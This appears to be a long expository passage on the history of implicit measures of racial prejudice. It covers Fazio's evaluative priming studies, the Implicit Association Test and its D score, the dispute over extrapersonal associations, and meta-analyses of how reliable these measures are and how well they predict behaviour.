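In 1989, Patricia Devine proposed an influential account of prejudice that posed a different problem for priming. She argued that everyone who grows up in a society learns its stereotypes, and that these come to mind automatically whether or not the person is prejudiced. Unprejudiced people reject the stereotype and consciously try to stop it from influencing them. If she is right, a test of automatic reactions mostly detects what people have learned from their culture, and reveals little about their own attitudes.

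Devine flashed words at people too briefly for them to notice. Some of the words named Black people as a group, and others came from the stereotype, such as "lazy", "ghetto" and "athletic". They then judged the ambiguous behaviour of a man whose race they did not know. Those who had been shown many such words thought him more hostile. This was equally true of people with high and low scores on the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate, for example, how much they agree that it is easy to understand the anger of Black Americans.

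Fazio and colleagues had two objections. First, words like "lazy" and "ghetto" are negative in themselves and may bring negative ideas to mind whatever a person thinks of Black people. A photograph of a face would be a fairer test, since it shows a person's group without describing that group. Second, the questionnaire might not separate prejudiced people from unprejudiced ones, which would explain why the two groups reacted alike.

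People's priming scores should be similar if faces activate a stereotype that everyone shares, and any differences should predict nothing. If faces instead activate personal evaluations, the scores should vary from person to person and predict how people judge and treat others.

### Fifty-three students and forty-eight faces

Fazio and colleagues recruited 53 students, 45 White and 8 Black, from 479 who had filled in the Modern Racism Scale in a large survey. Scores on the scale run from −14, the least prejudiced, to 14. The researchers took 25 students from the top tenth, who scored between 2 and 12, and 28 from the bottom tenth, who all scored −14.

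They told the students that the experiment was about whether judging the meaning of words is an automatic skill. The students first judged 24 adjectives without faces, which gave the baselines. After some practice at learning and recognising faces, they judged adjectives while trying to memorise the faces that came before them. Each colour photograph stayed on the screen for 315 milliseconds. The adjective appeared 135 milliseconds after the photograph disappeared, which was 450 milliseconds after the photograph first appeared.

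The experiment used 48 photographs. The researchers paired each of 12 Black faces with a White face of the same sex and used the same four adjectives after both. They included the other 24 photographs, half of them of Asian and Hispanic students, to keep participants from noticing that the experiment was about Black and White faces. A memory test afterwards confirmed that the participating students had paid attention to the photographs.

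To turn each student's responses into a single score, the researchers subtracted facilitation on bad adjectives from facilitation on good ones for every face. They then used a paired t test to compare the Black faces with their White counterparts. A t value is the average difference divided by a measure of how uncertain that average is. They converted t into a correlation, r, and then applied a standard transformation that spreads out the extreme values:

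r = t / √(t² + 11)

score = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The 11 is the number of pairs minus one. A negative score means the student reacted more negatively to the Black faces. For example, a hypothetical student with a t of −0.9 has an r of −0.26 and a score of about −0.27. Because the score comes from a t test, it depends on how consistent the differences are across pairs as well as how large they are. A student with a small difference in the same direction on every pair can score further from zero than one with large differences in both directions.

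White students averaged −.26 and Black students .33, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The White students' scores varied widely, and some were similar to those of Black students. The White students' pattern of responses did not depend on whether they had scored at the top or the bottom of the Modern Racism Scale.

The average White score is almost the same as the invented student's, and a t of −0.9 from twelve pairs could easily arise by chance. Such scores from 45 students are good evidence about the group but poor evidence about any one student. The reliability of individual priming scores later became a serious question.

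After the computer tasks, a Black woman who did not know the students' questionnaire scores spent about ten minutes explaining the experiment to each of them. She then rated how friendly and interested the student had been, paying particular attention to smiling, eye contact, distance and posture. On the way out, the students filled in what they thought was an unrelated survey for another university. It asked about the 1992 acquittal of four White police officers who had beaten a Black motorist, Rodney King, and about the Los Angeles riots that followed.

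The table gives the correlations among White students. High priming scores indicate favourable attitudes towards Black people, whereas high scores on the Modern Racism Scale indicate unfavourable ones, so if the measures work as intended, the correlations should be positive in the first column and negative in the second.

| Outcome (higher = more favourable to Black people) | Priming score | Modern Racism Scale |
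|---|---|---|
| Friendliness and interest toward the Black experimenter | .31 | −.09 |
| Blaming White people more than Black people for the riots | .32 | −.41 |
| Thinking the verdict unjust and Black anger justified | −.06 | −.53 |
| Rating Black faces as relatively attractive | .18 | −.35 |

The questionnaire predicted opinions about the verdict better than the priming score did, but it did not predict how the students behaved toward the experimenter. The priming score did predict their behaviour, but the correlation was .31, which accounts for only about 10 per cent of the differences in her ratings. As far as Fazio and colleagues knew, nobody had used automatic evaluations to predict behaviour before. The finding needed replication, as they warned, because it came from only 45 students and one rater.

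These results count against the strong version of Devine's account, in which everyone has the same automatic reaction to a Black face. If that were true, Black students should not show the opposite pattern to White students, and differences among White students should not predict how friendly they are. But people may also differ in how thoroughly they have absorbed a stereotype, depending on where they grew up and what they watched. The experiment cannot distinguish a student who has absorbed a hostile stereotype without believing it from one who dislikes Black people.

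A later study also suggests that the scores reflect how much race matters to a person. Fazio and Dunton (1997) showed students pairs of photographs and asked how similar the two people in each pair were. The people differed in race, gender and occupation, so students could base their judgments on any of these. Students whose priming scores had been far from zero a week earlier relied more on race than those whose scores had been close to zero. This was true whether their automatic reactions to Black faces were positive or negative.

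### What the questionnaire measured

In Study 1, the priming scores and the questionnaire were almost unrelated, with a correlation of .15, possibly because so many students had the lowest possible score on the questionnaire. For Study 2, Fazio and colleagues chose 49 White students whose questionnaire scores formed a rough bell curve around zero, and repeated the procedure. The students again reacted more negatively to Black faces on average, with a mean score of −.14. The correlation with the questionnaire was .28, just short of statistical significance and in the opposite direction from what would be expected, since students who looked less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to react more negatively to the Black faces.

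The researchers suspected that the questionnaire measured political conservatism as well as prejudice. Some of its items are about whether Black people get too much respect from the government or have received more economically than they deserve. A conservative who opposes government help for anyone may give the "prejudiced" answer for political reasons. In the first two studies, students with more conservative views on subjects such as taxes and defence spending did score as more prejudiced.

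The other suspicion was that students could tell what the questionnaire was about. John McConahay, who developed the scale, had worded it so that people could express negative feelings without seeming racist. In his experiments, White participants' answers to these items did not depend on whether the experimenter was Black or White. But the participants averaged −4.2 on a scale from −12 to 12, so they may have felt they had nothing to hide.

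Study 3 therefore used 58 of the highest scorers (−1 to 7) among 552 students, paired by identical scores. Two or three months later, one member of each pair filled in the scale for a Black female experimenter and the other for a White female experimenter. Each experimenter mentioned that she would type in the answers herself.

Scores fell in both groups, but they fell much further with the Black experimenter. People chosen for unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, so some drop was likely with either experimenter, but this cannot explain the large difference between the groups. People also differed in how much they adjusted. New scores correlated .68 with old ones in the White experimenter's group and only .29 in the Black experimenter's group, though the difference between these correlations was just short of significance.

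When people adjust their answers to a questionnaire to suit whoever will read them, the questionnaire has the same weakness as the ordinary rating forms that Jones and Sigall tried to improve on with their fake machine, the "bogus pipeline". Fazio and colleagues alluded to that machine when they asked in their subtitle whether priming was a "bona fide pipeline". Unlike the machine, priming does not require an elaborate deception about what it can do, or any report of the person's feelings.

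### Motivation and opportunity

The first three studies gave reason to doubt the questionnaire, so the researchers used Fazio's MODE model to predict who would answer it in line with their automatic reactions. MODE stands for "motivation and opportunity as determinants" of how attitudes guide behaviour. According to the model, an attitude that comes to mind automatically affects how a person sees the situation, and she acts on what she sees without necessarily thinking about her attitude. She can override this influence by deliberating, but only if she has the motivation, time and ability to do so. Most behaviour can involve both automatic and deliberate processes. For example, someone may feel an immediate dislike, notice it, and then correct for it well or badly.

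Study 4 measured the motivation directly. Of the 117 students who took part, 111 provided complete data. They did the priming task, now with 16 pairs of Black and White faces, and filled in the Modern Racism Scale. They also answered 17 questions about how much they wanted to avoid prejudiced reactions, such as whether they kept prejudiced thoughts to themselves and whether it is ever acceptable to express one's prejudices.

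Conservatism was the strongest predictor of scores on the Modern Racism Scale, and students who wanted to avoid prejudice scored lower. The priming score had no overall effect, but its relation to the scale depended on motivation. Among students with little motivation to control prejudice, those who reacted more negatively to Black faces gave more prejudiced answers, as one would expect if both tests measured the same attitude. Among highly motivated students, those with the most negative automatic reactions presented themselves as less prejudiced than those who had no such reaction to control.

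Fazio and colleagues think these students overcompensated. Overcompensation would also explain the backward correlation in Study 2 if most of the students in that study were highly motivated, but nobody had measured their motivation. The effect in Study 4 was modest. Conservatism, motivation and the priming score together accounted for about a third of the variation in questionnaire scores, and allowing the effect of the priming score to depend on motivation added another 3 percentage points.

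The model can also explain the results in the table from Study 1. A student who is asked whether the Rodney King verdict was just can see that the question is about race, and has time to choose an answer. Her answer should therefore agree with her responses to the questionnaire, which gives her the same reason and opportunity to be careful. She has much less control over how often she smiles or how far away she stands during a ten-minute conversation, so her automatic reaction is more likely to show. However, this explanation came after the results. The studies measured motivation but did not vary opportunity, which they could have done by having some students answer the questionnaire under time pressure.

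From these findings, Fazio and colleagues distinguished people who have no negative reaction, people who have one and do not mind expressing it, and people who have one and try to counteract it. They thought Devine had described the last group well but had wrongly assumed that everyone starts with the same reaction. They called the first group "truly nonprejudiced" and the second "truly prejudiced", which are strong conclusions to draw from differences of milliseconds in response time. It is also debatable whether the automatic reaction is a person's true attitude. Some people hold it back only because they are being watched, but the researchers accepted that others are sincerely unhappy to have it. Such a person's considered answers on a questionnaire may fairly state what she believes and how she intends to treat people.

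The MODE model can explain why the two tests disagree while assuming that a person has only one attitude. The same evaluation comes to mind during the priming task and the questionnaire, but only the questionnaire gives her the chance to decide how to respond to it. The evaluation can be conscious, since a student who tries to suppress a negative reaction must have at least some idea that she has one. Fazio and colleagues allow that other people may be unaware of their negative reactions and so see no need to control them. Someone who is aware of her reaction and someone who isn't could get the same score on the priming task.

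## The Implicit Association Test and the dispute over what it records, 1998-2007

Evaluative priming produces small differences in response time, so it is a rough guide to any one person's attitude. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998), produces much larger differences. It soon became popular well beyond psychology, and visitors to a public website completed about 1.2 million IATs between October 1998 and May 2002. In the same period, Fazio's group came to suspect that the scores partly reflected opinions people had heard but did not share.

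### Four categories and two keys

Greenwald and colleagues explain the test with a thought experiment. Someone sees a mixture of faces and first names, and has to say "hello" to anything male and "goodbye" to anything female. This is easy, but it becomes much harder if she has to say "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. She can still tell male from female, but the new rule requires different responses to faces and names that are associated in her memory.

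In the IAT, words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts each one by pressing a left or right key as fast as she can. Some words belong to one of two categories that people might evaluate differently, such as flowers and insects. The others are plainly pleasant or unpleasant, such as "happy" and "rotten". The standard version has seven blocks of trials.

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
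|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | flowers | insects |
| 2 | 20 | pleasant | unpleasant |
| 3 | 20 | flowers and pleasant | insects and unpleasant |
| 4 | 40 | flowers and pleasant | insects and unpleasant |
| 5 | 20 | insects | flowers |
| 6 | 20 | insects and pleasant | flowers and unpleasant |
| 7 | 40 | insects and pleasant | flowers and unpleasant |

In blocks 1, 2 and 5, the participant learns which key to use. In blocks 3 and 4, she presses the same key for "tulip" and "happy", which is the compatible pairing for anyone who prefers flowers to insects. In blocks 6 and 7, she presses the same key for "wasp" and "happy". Half the participants do the insect-pleasant pairing first.

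The 1998 version followed the same sequence with longer blocks. In the first experiment, 32 students sorted flowers and insects, and musical instruments and weapons. On average, they were 223 milliseconds faster with the compatible pairing if they did it first, and 129 milliseconds faster if they did it second. They were about as fast with the compatible pairing as when they sorted only one kind of word, so most of the difference came from the incompatible pairing slowing them down.

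### From insects to ethnic groups

Almost everyone prefers flowers to insects, so the second experiment tested attitudes on which people were likely to differ. Korean American and Japanese American students sorted Korean and Japanese surnames. Japan had occupied Korea from 1905 to 1945, so Greenwald and colleagues expected each group to favour its own names, and both did. The effect was larger among students who knew more of their group's language and had more family and friends from that group. This is good evidence that the test responds to something people acquire through experience, but the sample of 31 students was too small to show much about how precisely it does so.

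In the third experiment, 26 White American students sorted first names such as "Latisha" and "Betsy". They were 179 milliseconds faster on average when White names shared a key with pleasant words. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 had rated Black and White people equally or Black people more favourably. All but one of these 19 had IAT scores that favoured White people. The average correlation between explicit measures and IAT scores in this experiment was .14.

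Greenwald and colleagues described the result as a sign of how widespread "unconscious forms of prejudice" are, but the experiment did not test the students' awareness. Fazio and Olson (2003) argued in *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research* that no implicit measure can by itself show a lack of awareness.

The White students were also more familiar with the White names, and people tend to like what is familiar. Familiarity cannot explain the first experiment, because the insect and weapon words are more common in English than the flower and instrument words. Greenwald and colleagues reported that early follow-up experiments had not found that familiarity explained the ethnic preferences either.

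### The D score

The 1998 paper scored the test by comparing average response times in the two pairings, after a logarithmic transformation to reduce the influence of very slow responses. This method gave slower people more extreme scores. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, looked at strong supporters of George W. Bush and Al Gore who had taken an election version of the test on the website. When they scored it by the simple difference in mean response times, the slowest twentieth appeared to prefer their candidate almost six times as much as the fastest twentieth did, a gap probably too large to reflect partisanship alone.

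Their solution, the D score, divides each person's difference by the variability of that person's response times. The procedure first removes any response that took longer than 10 seconds and excludes anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds. It then replaces the response time for each error with the average time for correct responses in that block plus 600 milliseconds. The calculation below uses invented times, in milliseconds, for someone who did the compatible pairing first.

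| | Blocks 3 and 6 | Blocks 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible: mean of correct responses | 780 | 700 |
| Compatible: errors | 1 of 20 | 2 of 40 |
| Compatible: mean with penalties | 810 | 730 |
| Incompatible: mean of correct responses | 960 | 820 |
| Incompatible: errors | 2 of 20 | 4 of 40 |
| Incompatible: mean with penalties | 1,020 | 880 |
| Difference | 210 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 350 | 300 |
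| Difference ÷ standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In block 3, for example, one error in 20 trials adds 600 ÷ 20 = 30 milliseconds to the mean. The standard deviation measures how much the person's times vary across the two blocks taken together. D is the average of the two ratios in the last row:

D = (0.60 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.55

Errors aside, doubling a person's response time on every trial would double both the differences and the standard deviations, so D would stay the same. D resembles Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, but the standard deviation in d includes only the variation within each condition. The standard deviation in D also includes the gap between the two pairings, so D cannot go much above 2 or below -2.

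Researchers had treated blocks 3 and 6 as practice and discarded their data. Greenwald and colleagues found that scores from these blocks agreed better with people's stated preferences than scores from the later blocks did, so the new method uses data from both sets of blocks.

Greenwald and colleagues used agreement with stated preferences as one of their two main criteria for choosing a scoring method. With one version of D, the correlation between the IAT and self-report rose from .69 to .79 for the election, from .29 to .36 for race and from .11 to .17 for age. The 1998 paper had treated low correlations with self-report as a sign that the IAT measured something different. The 2003 paper uses an analogy to explain why a better score should still raise them. Height and weight are different things, but a more accurate ruler will increase the correlation between them because taller people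 tend to weigh more. Similarly, if an association contributes both to the IAT and to what people say, a better score should correlate more highly with what they say. This argument is sound as long as the two measures share the attitude and not something else. Greenwald and colleagues give the example of a mathematics test that correlates better with a verbal test after someone adds more word problems, though they saw no plausible equivalent in the IAT.

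Scores tend to favour whichever pairing people do first, so someone with no racial preference might look slightly pro-White or pro-Black depending on the order. A D of zero therefore does not necessarily mean that a person has no preference. The new score did not fix this, and it made the problem slightly worse on two of the four tests that Greenwald and colleagues analysed. Extra practice after the keys change seems to reduce this order effect. People who have taken an IAT before also get less extreme scores, which makes it harder to compare a person's scores before and after an event.

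### How the IAT differs from priming

Greenwald and colleagues estimated the average IAT effect in 1998 at 154 milliseconds, compared with 64 milliseconds in seven earlier priming experiments. In standard deviations, the IAT effect was about twice as large, so a researcher could detect it with about a quarter as many participants. The comparison was rough because the experiments used different materials. The larger effect is an advantage only if the extra milliseconds are caused by the attitude being measured.

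In the usual priming task, the attitude object, such as a face or word, appears before the target, and participants do not have to classify it. In the IAT, they have to classify every item, and the category labels stay in view throughout. De Houwer (2001) gave British participants an IAT with the categories "British" and "foreign". The British names included a mass murderer, and the foreign names included both Einstein and Hitler. Participants found "British" easier to combine with "pleasant" whether or not the individuals were admirable. They were apparently responding to the category and had little reason to think about the individuals.

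The items can still change what people take the category to be. When Govan and Williams used unpleasant plants such as the Venus flytrap for the flower category and popular insects such as ladybirds for the insect category, the usual preference for flowers reversed. Olson and Fazio (2003), in *Relations Between Implicit Measures of Prejudice*, found that racial IAT scores corresponded to priming scores only when the priming task encouraged people to classify the faces by race. Someone who dislikes a group in the abstract may thus react differently to a particular member of it, and the IAT probably detects mainly the reaction to the group.

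The IAT score is also always relative. A woman who loves flowers and likes insects can get the same D as one who is indifferent to flowers and hates insects. Priming can give a separate score for insects. On a racial IAT, a score that favours White people could come from liking White people, disliking Black people, or both.

### Knowing that other people like peanuts

Olson and Fazio (2004), in *Reducing the Influence of Extrapersonal Associations on the Implicit Association Test*, made the more basic objection that a person's knowledge about an object can affect his score even when it doesn't affect his attitude. In their example, someone with a severe peanut allergy may gag at the sight of a peanut, but he still knows that other people like peanuts, and perhaps that the inventor George Washington Carver found hundreds of uses for them. When "peanuts" and "pleasant" share a key, this knowledge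 helps him remember which key to press, so he responds faster and his score overstates how much he likes peanuts.

Olson and Fazio call such knowledge an extrapersonal association. It is available in his memory, but it is not part of his attitude and does not come to mind automatically when he sees a peanut. It can come from the culture at large or from one particular person. Olson and Fazio do not assume that people approve of all their own attitudes. Someone's dislike of a group can be a personal attitude even if he wishes he didn't have it.

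In *Attitudes and the Implicit Association Test*, Karpinski and Hilton (2001) compared attitudes to apples and candy bars and found no correlation between IAT scores and the preferences people reported. Those reports predicted which of the two people chose when offered one, while IAT scores did not. People have little reason to lie about candy bars, and they have usually eaten enough of them to know whether they like them. Karpinski and Hilton suggested that the IAT scores reflected the good reputation of apples.

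Olson and Fazio also noted that about 80 per cent of White participants showed some negativity toward Black people on the IAT, compared with about half on priming measures. They attributed the difference to common knowledge of the media's hostile portrayal of Black people. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because priming could find fewer negative people even if both tests measured the same attitude. If priming is less precise and the average reaction is only mildly negative, chance will push more people's priming scores to the other side of zero. Their point about Black participants is stronger, because these participants had favoured Black faces in Fazio's priming experiment but showed no preference for their own group on the IAT. Knowledge of the same portrayal could explain this, though some Black participants may have absorbed part of it into their own attitudes.

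### Two boys and a Pokémon

Testing the objection directly requires knowing which associations belong to the participant's attitude and which do not. In *The influence of experimentally created extrapersonal associations on the Implicit Association Test*, Han, Olson and Fazio (2006) therefore created both kinds in the laboratory. They gave students cards that described two obscure Pokémon, Shelder and Metapod, and presented Shelder as clearly the stronger fighter. All the students preferred Shelder and wrote down their reasons.

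The students then watched a video of two ten-year-old boys giving their opinions. In one version, the boys also preferred Shelder. In the other, they preferred Metapod for no good reason, and one said it "resembles a cocoon, kind of, with two eyes". Students who saw the second version rated the boys' judgement as below average for their age.

The 123 students in the final sample then did a priming task, in which the names of the two Pokémon flashed up for 28 milliseconds, followed by an IAT. The average IAT score (D) in favour of Shelder was .21 among students who had seen the boys agree with them and .10 among those who had not. The score did not depend on how foolish a student thought the boys were. The priming task detected a preference for Shelder, but the video had no detectable effect on the result. When the students could choose a card to take home, 92 per cent took Shelder, and the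 boys' opinion made little difference to their choice.

The boys' views clearly affected the IAT, and they had apparently not changed what the students thought of Shelder. But every student saw one of the two videos, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hearing a foolish opinion from the effect of hearing a sensible one repeated. The evidence that the videos did not affect the priming measure is also weaker than the evidence that they affected the IAT. The preference for Shelder on the priming measure was only 14 milliseconds for negative words and 3 for positive ones, so a reduction would have been hard to detect. When Han and colleagues compared the two tests directly, the difference in how much the videos affected them was not quite statistically significant (p = .073).

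### "Pleasant" or "I like"

Olson and Fazio thought that the standard IAT encourages people to draw on more than their own attitudes. The labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" suggest that there is a right answer, and people see an error message when they get it wrong. Their personalised version uses the labels "I like" and "I don't like" and has no error message.

In Olson and Fazio's first experiment, 73 students who were not Black took both versions with Black and White names. The personalised version also replaced words like "murder" with words that students disagree about, such as "coffee" and "football". The average difference in favour of White names was 163 milliseconds on the standard version and 132 on the personalised one. Students were slower overall on the personalised version, so the second experiment used the same words in both. The differences were then 209 and 167 milliseconds.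 But when they scored the second experiment with a variant of the D score, the averages were .51 and .46, and the gap could easily have been due to chance.

The smaller racial bias on the personalised version doesn't show that it is more accurate, since a less sensitive test would also produce smaller scores. The experiments on apples and candy bars, and on Bush and Gore, are more useful because people's stated preferences on those topics are probably honest. The personalised version matched those preferences better than the standard one did in both experiments. For the snacks, it also predicted what people said they had eaten and intended to eat. Han and colleagues then repeated the Pokémon experiment with both versions, and the boys' opinions affected scores only on the standard one.

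### The reply

Brian Nosek, one of the three psychologists who developed the D score, offered a different explanation for the success of the personalised test. When the keys are labelled "I like" and "I don't like" and the test doesn't flag errors, a participant who sees a White face may press "I like" because she likes it, instead of sorting it by race as instructed. Nosek and Hansen (2008) tested this in *Personalizing the Implicit Association Test Increases Explicit Evaluation of Target Concepts*, which reports a study of 58 topics and six smaller studies, with 15,667 participants in total. People who took the personalised version were more likely to rate the items explicitly. Nosek and Hansen think this explains why its results agree more closely with questionnaires, since people are partly answering the same question in both.

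This is a serious problem for the personalised test. It can explain the second Pokémon experiment, because students who were reporting that they liked Shelder would not have been swayed by the boys. It may also apply to *Detecting Attitude Change with the Implicit Association Test*, which describes two experiments in which the personalised version seemed better at detecting changes in people's attitudes. But Nosek and Hansen's explanation concerns only the personalised test, so it does not explain why opinions that the students thought foolish changed their scores on the standard IAT in both Pokémon experiments.

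Mahzarin Banaji, another of the D score's creators, argued that people are largely products of their culture, so it makes little sense to separate what is personal in their minds from what is cultural. Olson and Fazio agree that attitudes often come from the culture. They claim only that a person's attitude can differ from the prevailing one, as the man with the peanut allergy shows. They admit that it is hard to tell whether a given piece of information has contributed to someone's attitude, and that what is extrapersonal for one person can be the basis of another's attitude.

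Banaji's argument is much more convincing for race than for peanuts. Hearing that other people enjoy peanuts will not make the man with the allergy eat one. But a man who has watched hundreds of hostile news reports about Black people may well be more wary of a Black stranger, even if he thinks the reports unfair. If an association affects how he treats people, it matters in practice, and on Fazio's definition it may be part of his attitude whether he accepts it or not. The IAT cannot show whether the association affects his behaviour, because he would get the same score either way. Finding out requires studies of how people act outside the test, and psychologists carried out many of these over the following years.

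### Three readings of a changed score

Other researchers found that IAT scores were surprisingly easy to change. White participants showed less racial bias after watching a film clip of a happy Black family gathering than after watching one involving a gang. They also showed less bias after seeing pictures of admired Black people and disliked White people, or when a Black experimenter gave them the test. Some psychologists concluded that automatic attitudes themselves change easily. Fazio objected in 2007 that a changed score can mean at least three different things.

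One possibility is that the attitude has changed, so that the person now associates the object with a different evaluation in memory. Fazio accepts that this happens and cites several training experiments as likely cases. But he doubts that a few minutes of film could change an attitude, given how well strong attitudes resist counterarguments.

Alternatively, the participant's attitude may be the same, but the film of the family gathering may help her remember that "Black" and "pleasant" share a key, just as the boys' praise of Metapod helped the students. Fazio thinks this explains many of the IAT results.

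It cannot explain similar changes in priming, where there is no shared key to remember. In priming experiments, Black faces evoked less negativity when they appeared against the interior of a church than when they appeared on a street corner. Fazio argues that participants were evaluating different things in the two settings. He took the idea from Solomon Asch, who in 1948 discussed the statement that "a little rebellion, now and then, is a good thing". Americans liked it better when they believed that Thomas Jefferson had written it than when they believed Lenin had. Asch argued that "rebellion" means something different coming from Lenin, so people were judging a different statement, whereas psychologists had usually attributed the difference to the author's prestige. By Fazio's reasoning, a participant may see the man in the church mainly as a churchgoer and the man on the street corner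 mainly as a possible threat. He applies the same reasoning to water, which evokes more positive reactions in thirsty people, and to cigarettes, which evoke more positive reactions in heavy smokers who have gone without smoking.

This reading fits the evidence that people classify the same object in different ways, but it makes the claim that attitudes are stable harder to test. If the same man seen against two backgrounds counts as two attitude objects, almost any effect of context can be explained as a change of object. The reading also brings Fazio closer to Schwarz, who holds that people evaluate whatever the situation brings to mind. Researchers can still tell the readings apart to some extent. A change that lasts after the film or the church background is gone, and that appears on several kinds of test, is probably a change in the attitude. If the change appears only on the standard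 IAT, the test is the more likely cause.

### A measure without a stopwatch

Such comparisons are more informative if the tests work in different ways, and both priming and the IAT depend on response time. Payne, Cheng, Govorun and Stewart (2005), in *An Inkblot for Attitudes*, introduced a test that does not, the affect misattribution procedure. Participants see a photograph for a fraction of a second, followed by a Chinese character that means nothing to them. They have to ignore the photograph and judge whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. People tend to mistake their reaction to the photograph for a reaction to the character. If someone calls 60 per cent of the characters pleasant after White faces and 45 per cent after Black faces, their score is the difference, 15 percentage points.

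The procedure does not score speed, so slow responders do not get inflated scores, and participants have no shared keys to remember. Payne and his colleagues found that the effect persisted even when they warned people that the photographs might influence them. However, a participant with no opinion about a Chinese character could deliberately rate the photograph instead, which would give the procedure the same weakness that Nosek and Hansen found in the personalised IAT.

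## How reliable and predictive implicit measures proved to be, 2009-2026

In 1995, Fazio and colleagues found that priming scores predicted how friendly White students were to a Black experimenter, based on 45 students and one rater. Psychologists then ran hundreds of similar studies, mostly with the IAT, and from 2009 they pooled the results in meta-analyses. In the largest of these, the average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour toward social groups was about .10. The correlation is low partly because people's scores change a good deal from one test to the next.

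### The same person, tested twice

Psychologists usually check reliability in two ways. Internal consistency is how well the trials within one sitting agree, for example whether someone who looks biased on the odd-numbered trials also looks biased on the even-numbered ones. The retest correlation compares people's scores on two occasions. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Lai (2020) pooled both figures from 166 articles.

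| Test | Internal consistency | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | .80 | .50 |
| Affect misattribution procedure | .81 | .52 |
| Evaluative priming | .53 | .26 |

Explicit measures, such as questionnaires, produce more stable scores than implicit measures. In *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*, Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) examined experiments that tested people before and after a treatment. The two sets of scores correlated .35 on average for implicit measures and .74 for explicit ones.

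These figures mean that if two people picked at random take the IAT twice, the one who scores higher the first time will also score higher the second time in about 67 per cent of cases, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. The figure is 58 per cent for evaluative priming and about 75 per cent for a questionnaire with a retest correlation of .74.

A single IAT is therefore a poor basis for telling someone how biased she is. Greenwald, who co-invented the test, accepts this. He and Lai consider most implicit measures good enough for research on correlations but not for diagnosing individuals. Their example is an IAT that pairs words about oneself with words about death. In a study by Nock and colleagues, it predicted the odds that people would attempt suicide in the next six months, but Greenwald and Lai say this does not justify using it to predict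 whether a particular patient is about to do so.

Average scores are much more reliable than individual scores, because random errors cancel out across many people. In a web sample of 732,881 people, the average race IAT score was 0.86 standard deviations from zero, in favour of White people, compared with 0.31 for the average stated preference.

Most of the inconsistency between retests is probably measurement error rather than real change in attitudes, because the correlations are low even over short intervals. Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020), a post on a blog critical of the IAT, cites retest correlations of about .4 within a few hours and .22 to .30 within a few days. Two similar race IATs in the same session correlated only about .2, and few people change their minds about race within an hour.

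Measurement error also limits how well a test can predict anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If an attitude truly correlates .30 with a behaviour, and both measures have a reliability of .50, a researcher will observe a correlation of about .15. A low observed correlation can therefore come from a weak relationship or from unreliable measures.

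### Four estimates of prediction

Greenwald, Poehlman, Uhlmann and Banaji published the first large meta-analysis of IAT prediction in 2009. It covered nine areas, including politics, shopping, drug use and race. They concluded that the IAT predicted behaviour better than self-report in the two areas that concerned relations between social groups, and worse in the other seven.

*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) re-examined the studies on race and ethnicity and added newer ones. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) also included other groups, such as women, older people and people with mental illnesses. Cameron, Brown-Iannuzzi and Payne pooled the research on priming in 2012. Greenwald and Lai compared the four results.

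| Meta-analysis | Test and subject | Samples | People | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | IAT, nine areas | 184 | 14,900 | .27 |
| Cameron and colleagues, 2012 | Priming, many kinds of behaviour | 86 | 10,949 | .28 |
| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | IAT, race and ethnicity | 86 | 17,470 | .14 |
| Kurdi and colleagues, 2018 | IAT, social groups in general | 253 | 36,071 | .10 |

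A correlation of .27 accounts for about 7 per cent of the differences in behaviour, and one of .10 for 1 per cent. In 1969 Wicker found a typical correlation of .15 between questionnaires and behaviour, so implicit measures have predicted discrimination no better than the questionnaires that disappointed him.

The higher and lower figures probably differ mainly because of their subject matter. Someone who likes one presidential candidate usually dislikes the other, has little reason to hide it and votes accordingly. Racial attitudes differ in all three respects. The .28 for priming does not show that priming predicts behaviour better than the IAT, because Cameron and colleagues included much behaviour unrelated to discrimination. Greenwald and Lai add that researchers may have been more reluctant to publish null results in the early years, and that later teams may have searched harder for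 studies of every kind.

Oswald and colleagues also disagreed with the 2009 team's method of averaging all the outcomes in a sample into a single correlation, even when those outcomes measured quite different things. They kept about 300 correlations separate and corrected what they considered errors in the earlier data, including a result that came from fabricated data.

The IAT's correlation with outcomes varied by the type of outcome. It was .42 for brain activity, but that figure came from only eight small samples, and brain activity is not discriminatory behavior. For the other types, the correlations ranged from .07 to .19. Explicit measures averaged .12, so the IAT had no real advantage over asking people directly.

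However, the explicit measures that the IAT matched in these studies were poor. Earlier meta-analyses had found correlations of .24 and .26 between prejudice questionnaires and behaviour. Researchers who used the IAT often added only a few general questions that had little to do with the behaviour they wanted to predict. Some asked how people felt about a group and then tried to predict whether those people would find a defendant guilty.

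### Forty people per study

Kurdi and colleagues think the average correlation is the wrong thing to look at. They estimate that the true correlation would lie between −.14 and .32 in nine out of ten comparable studies. Some of the studies had little chance of finding a link, including one that related racial attitudes to smoking.

Well-designed studies found stronger correlations between IAT scores and behaviour. The IAT is a relative measure, so it should predict the difference between someone's donations to a White and a Black student group better than donations to the Black group alone. The average correlation was .37 in studies that compared two groups in this way, used the standard IAT with clearly opposite attributes, focused on prediction and chose behaviour closely related to the association, compared with .02 in studies that did none of these things.

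The correlation of .37 is encouraging, but it rests on 13 results, and Kurdi and colleagues used the same data to decide which features make a good study. One feature was whether the abstract presented the link with behaviour as the main subject. They acknowledge that researchers may have emphasised the link because they had found one. Another feature was how closely the behaviour corresponded to the association. This correspondence mattered when the coders knew the results, but not reliably when a coder did not know them. New studies that commit to these design features in advance would be a better test.

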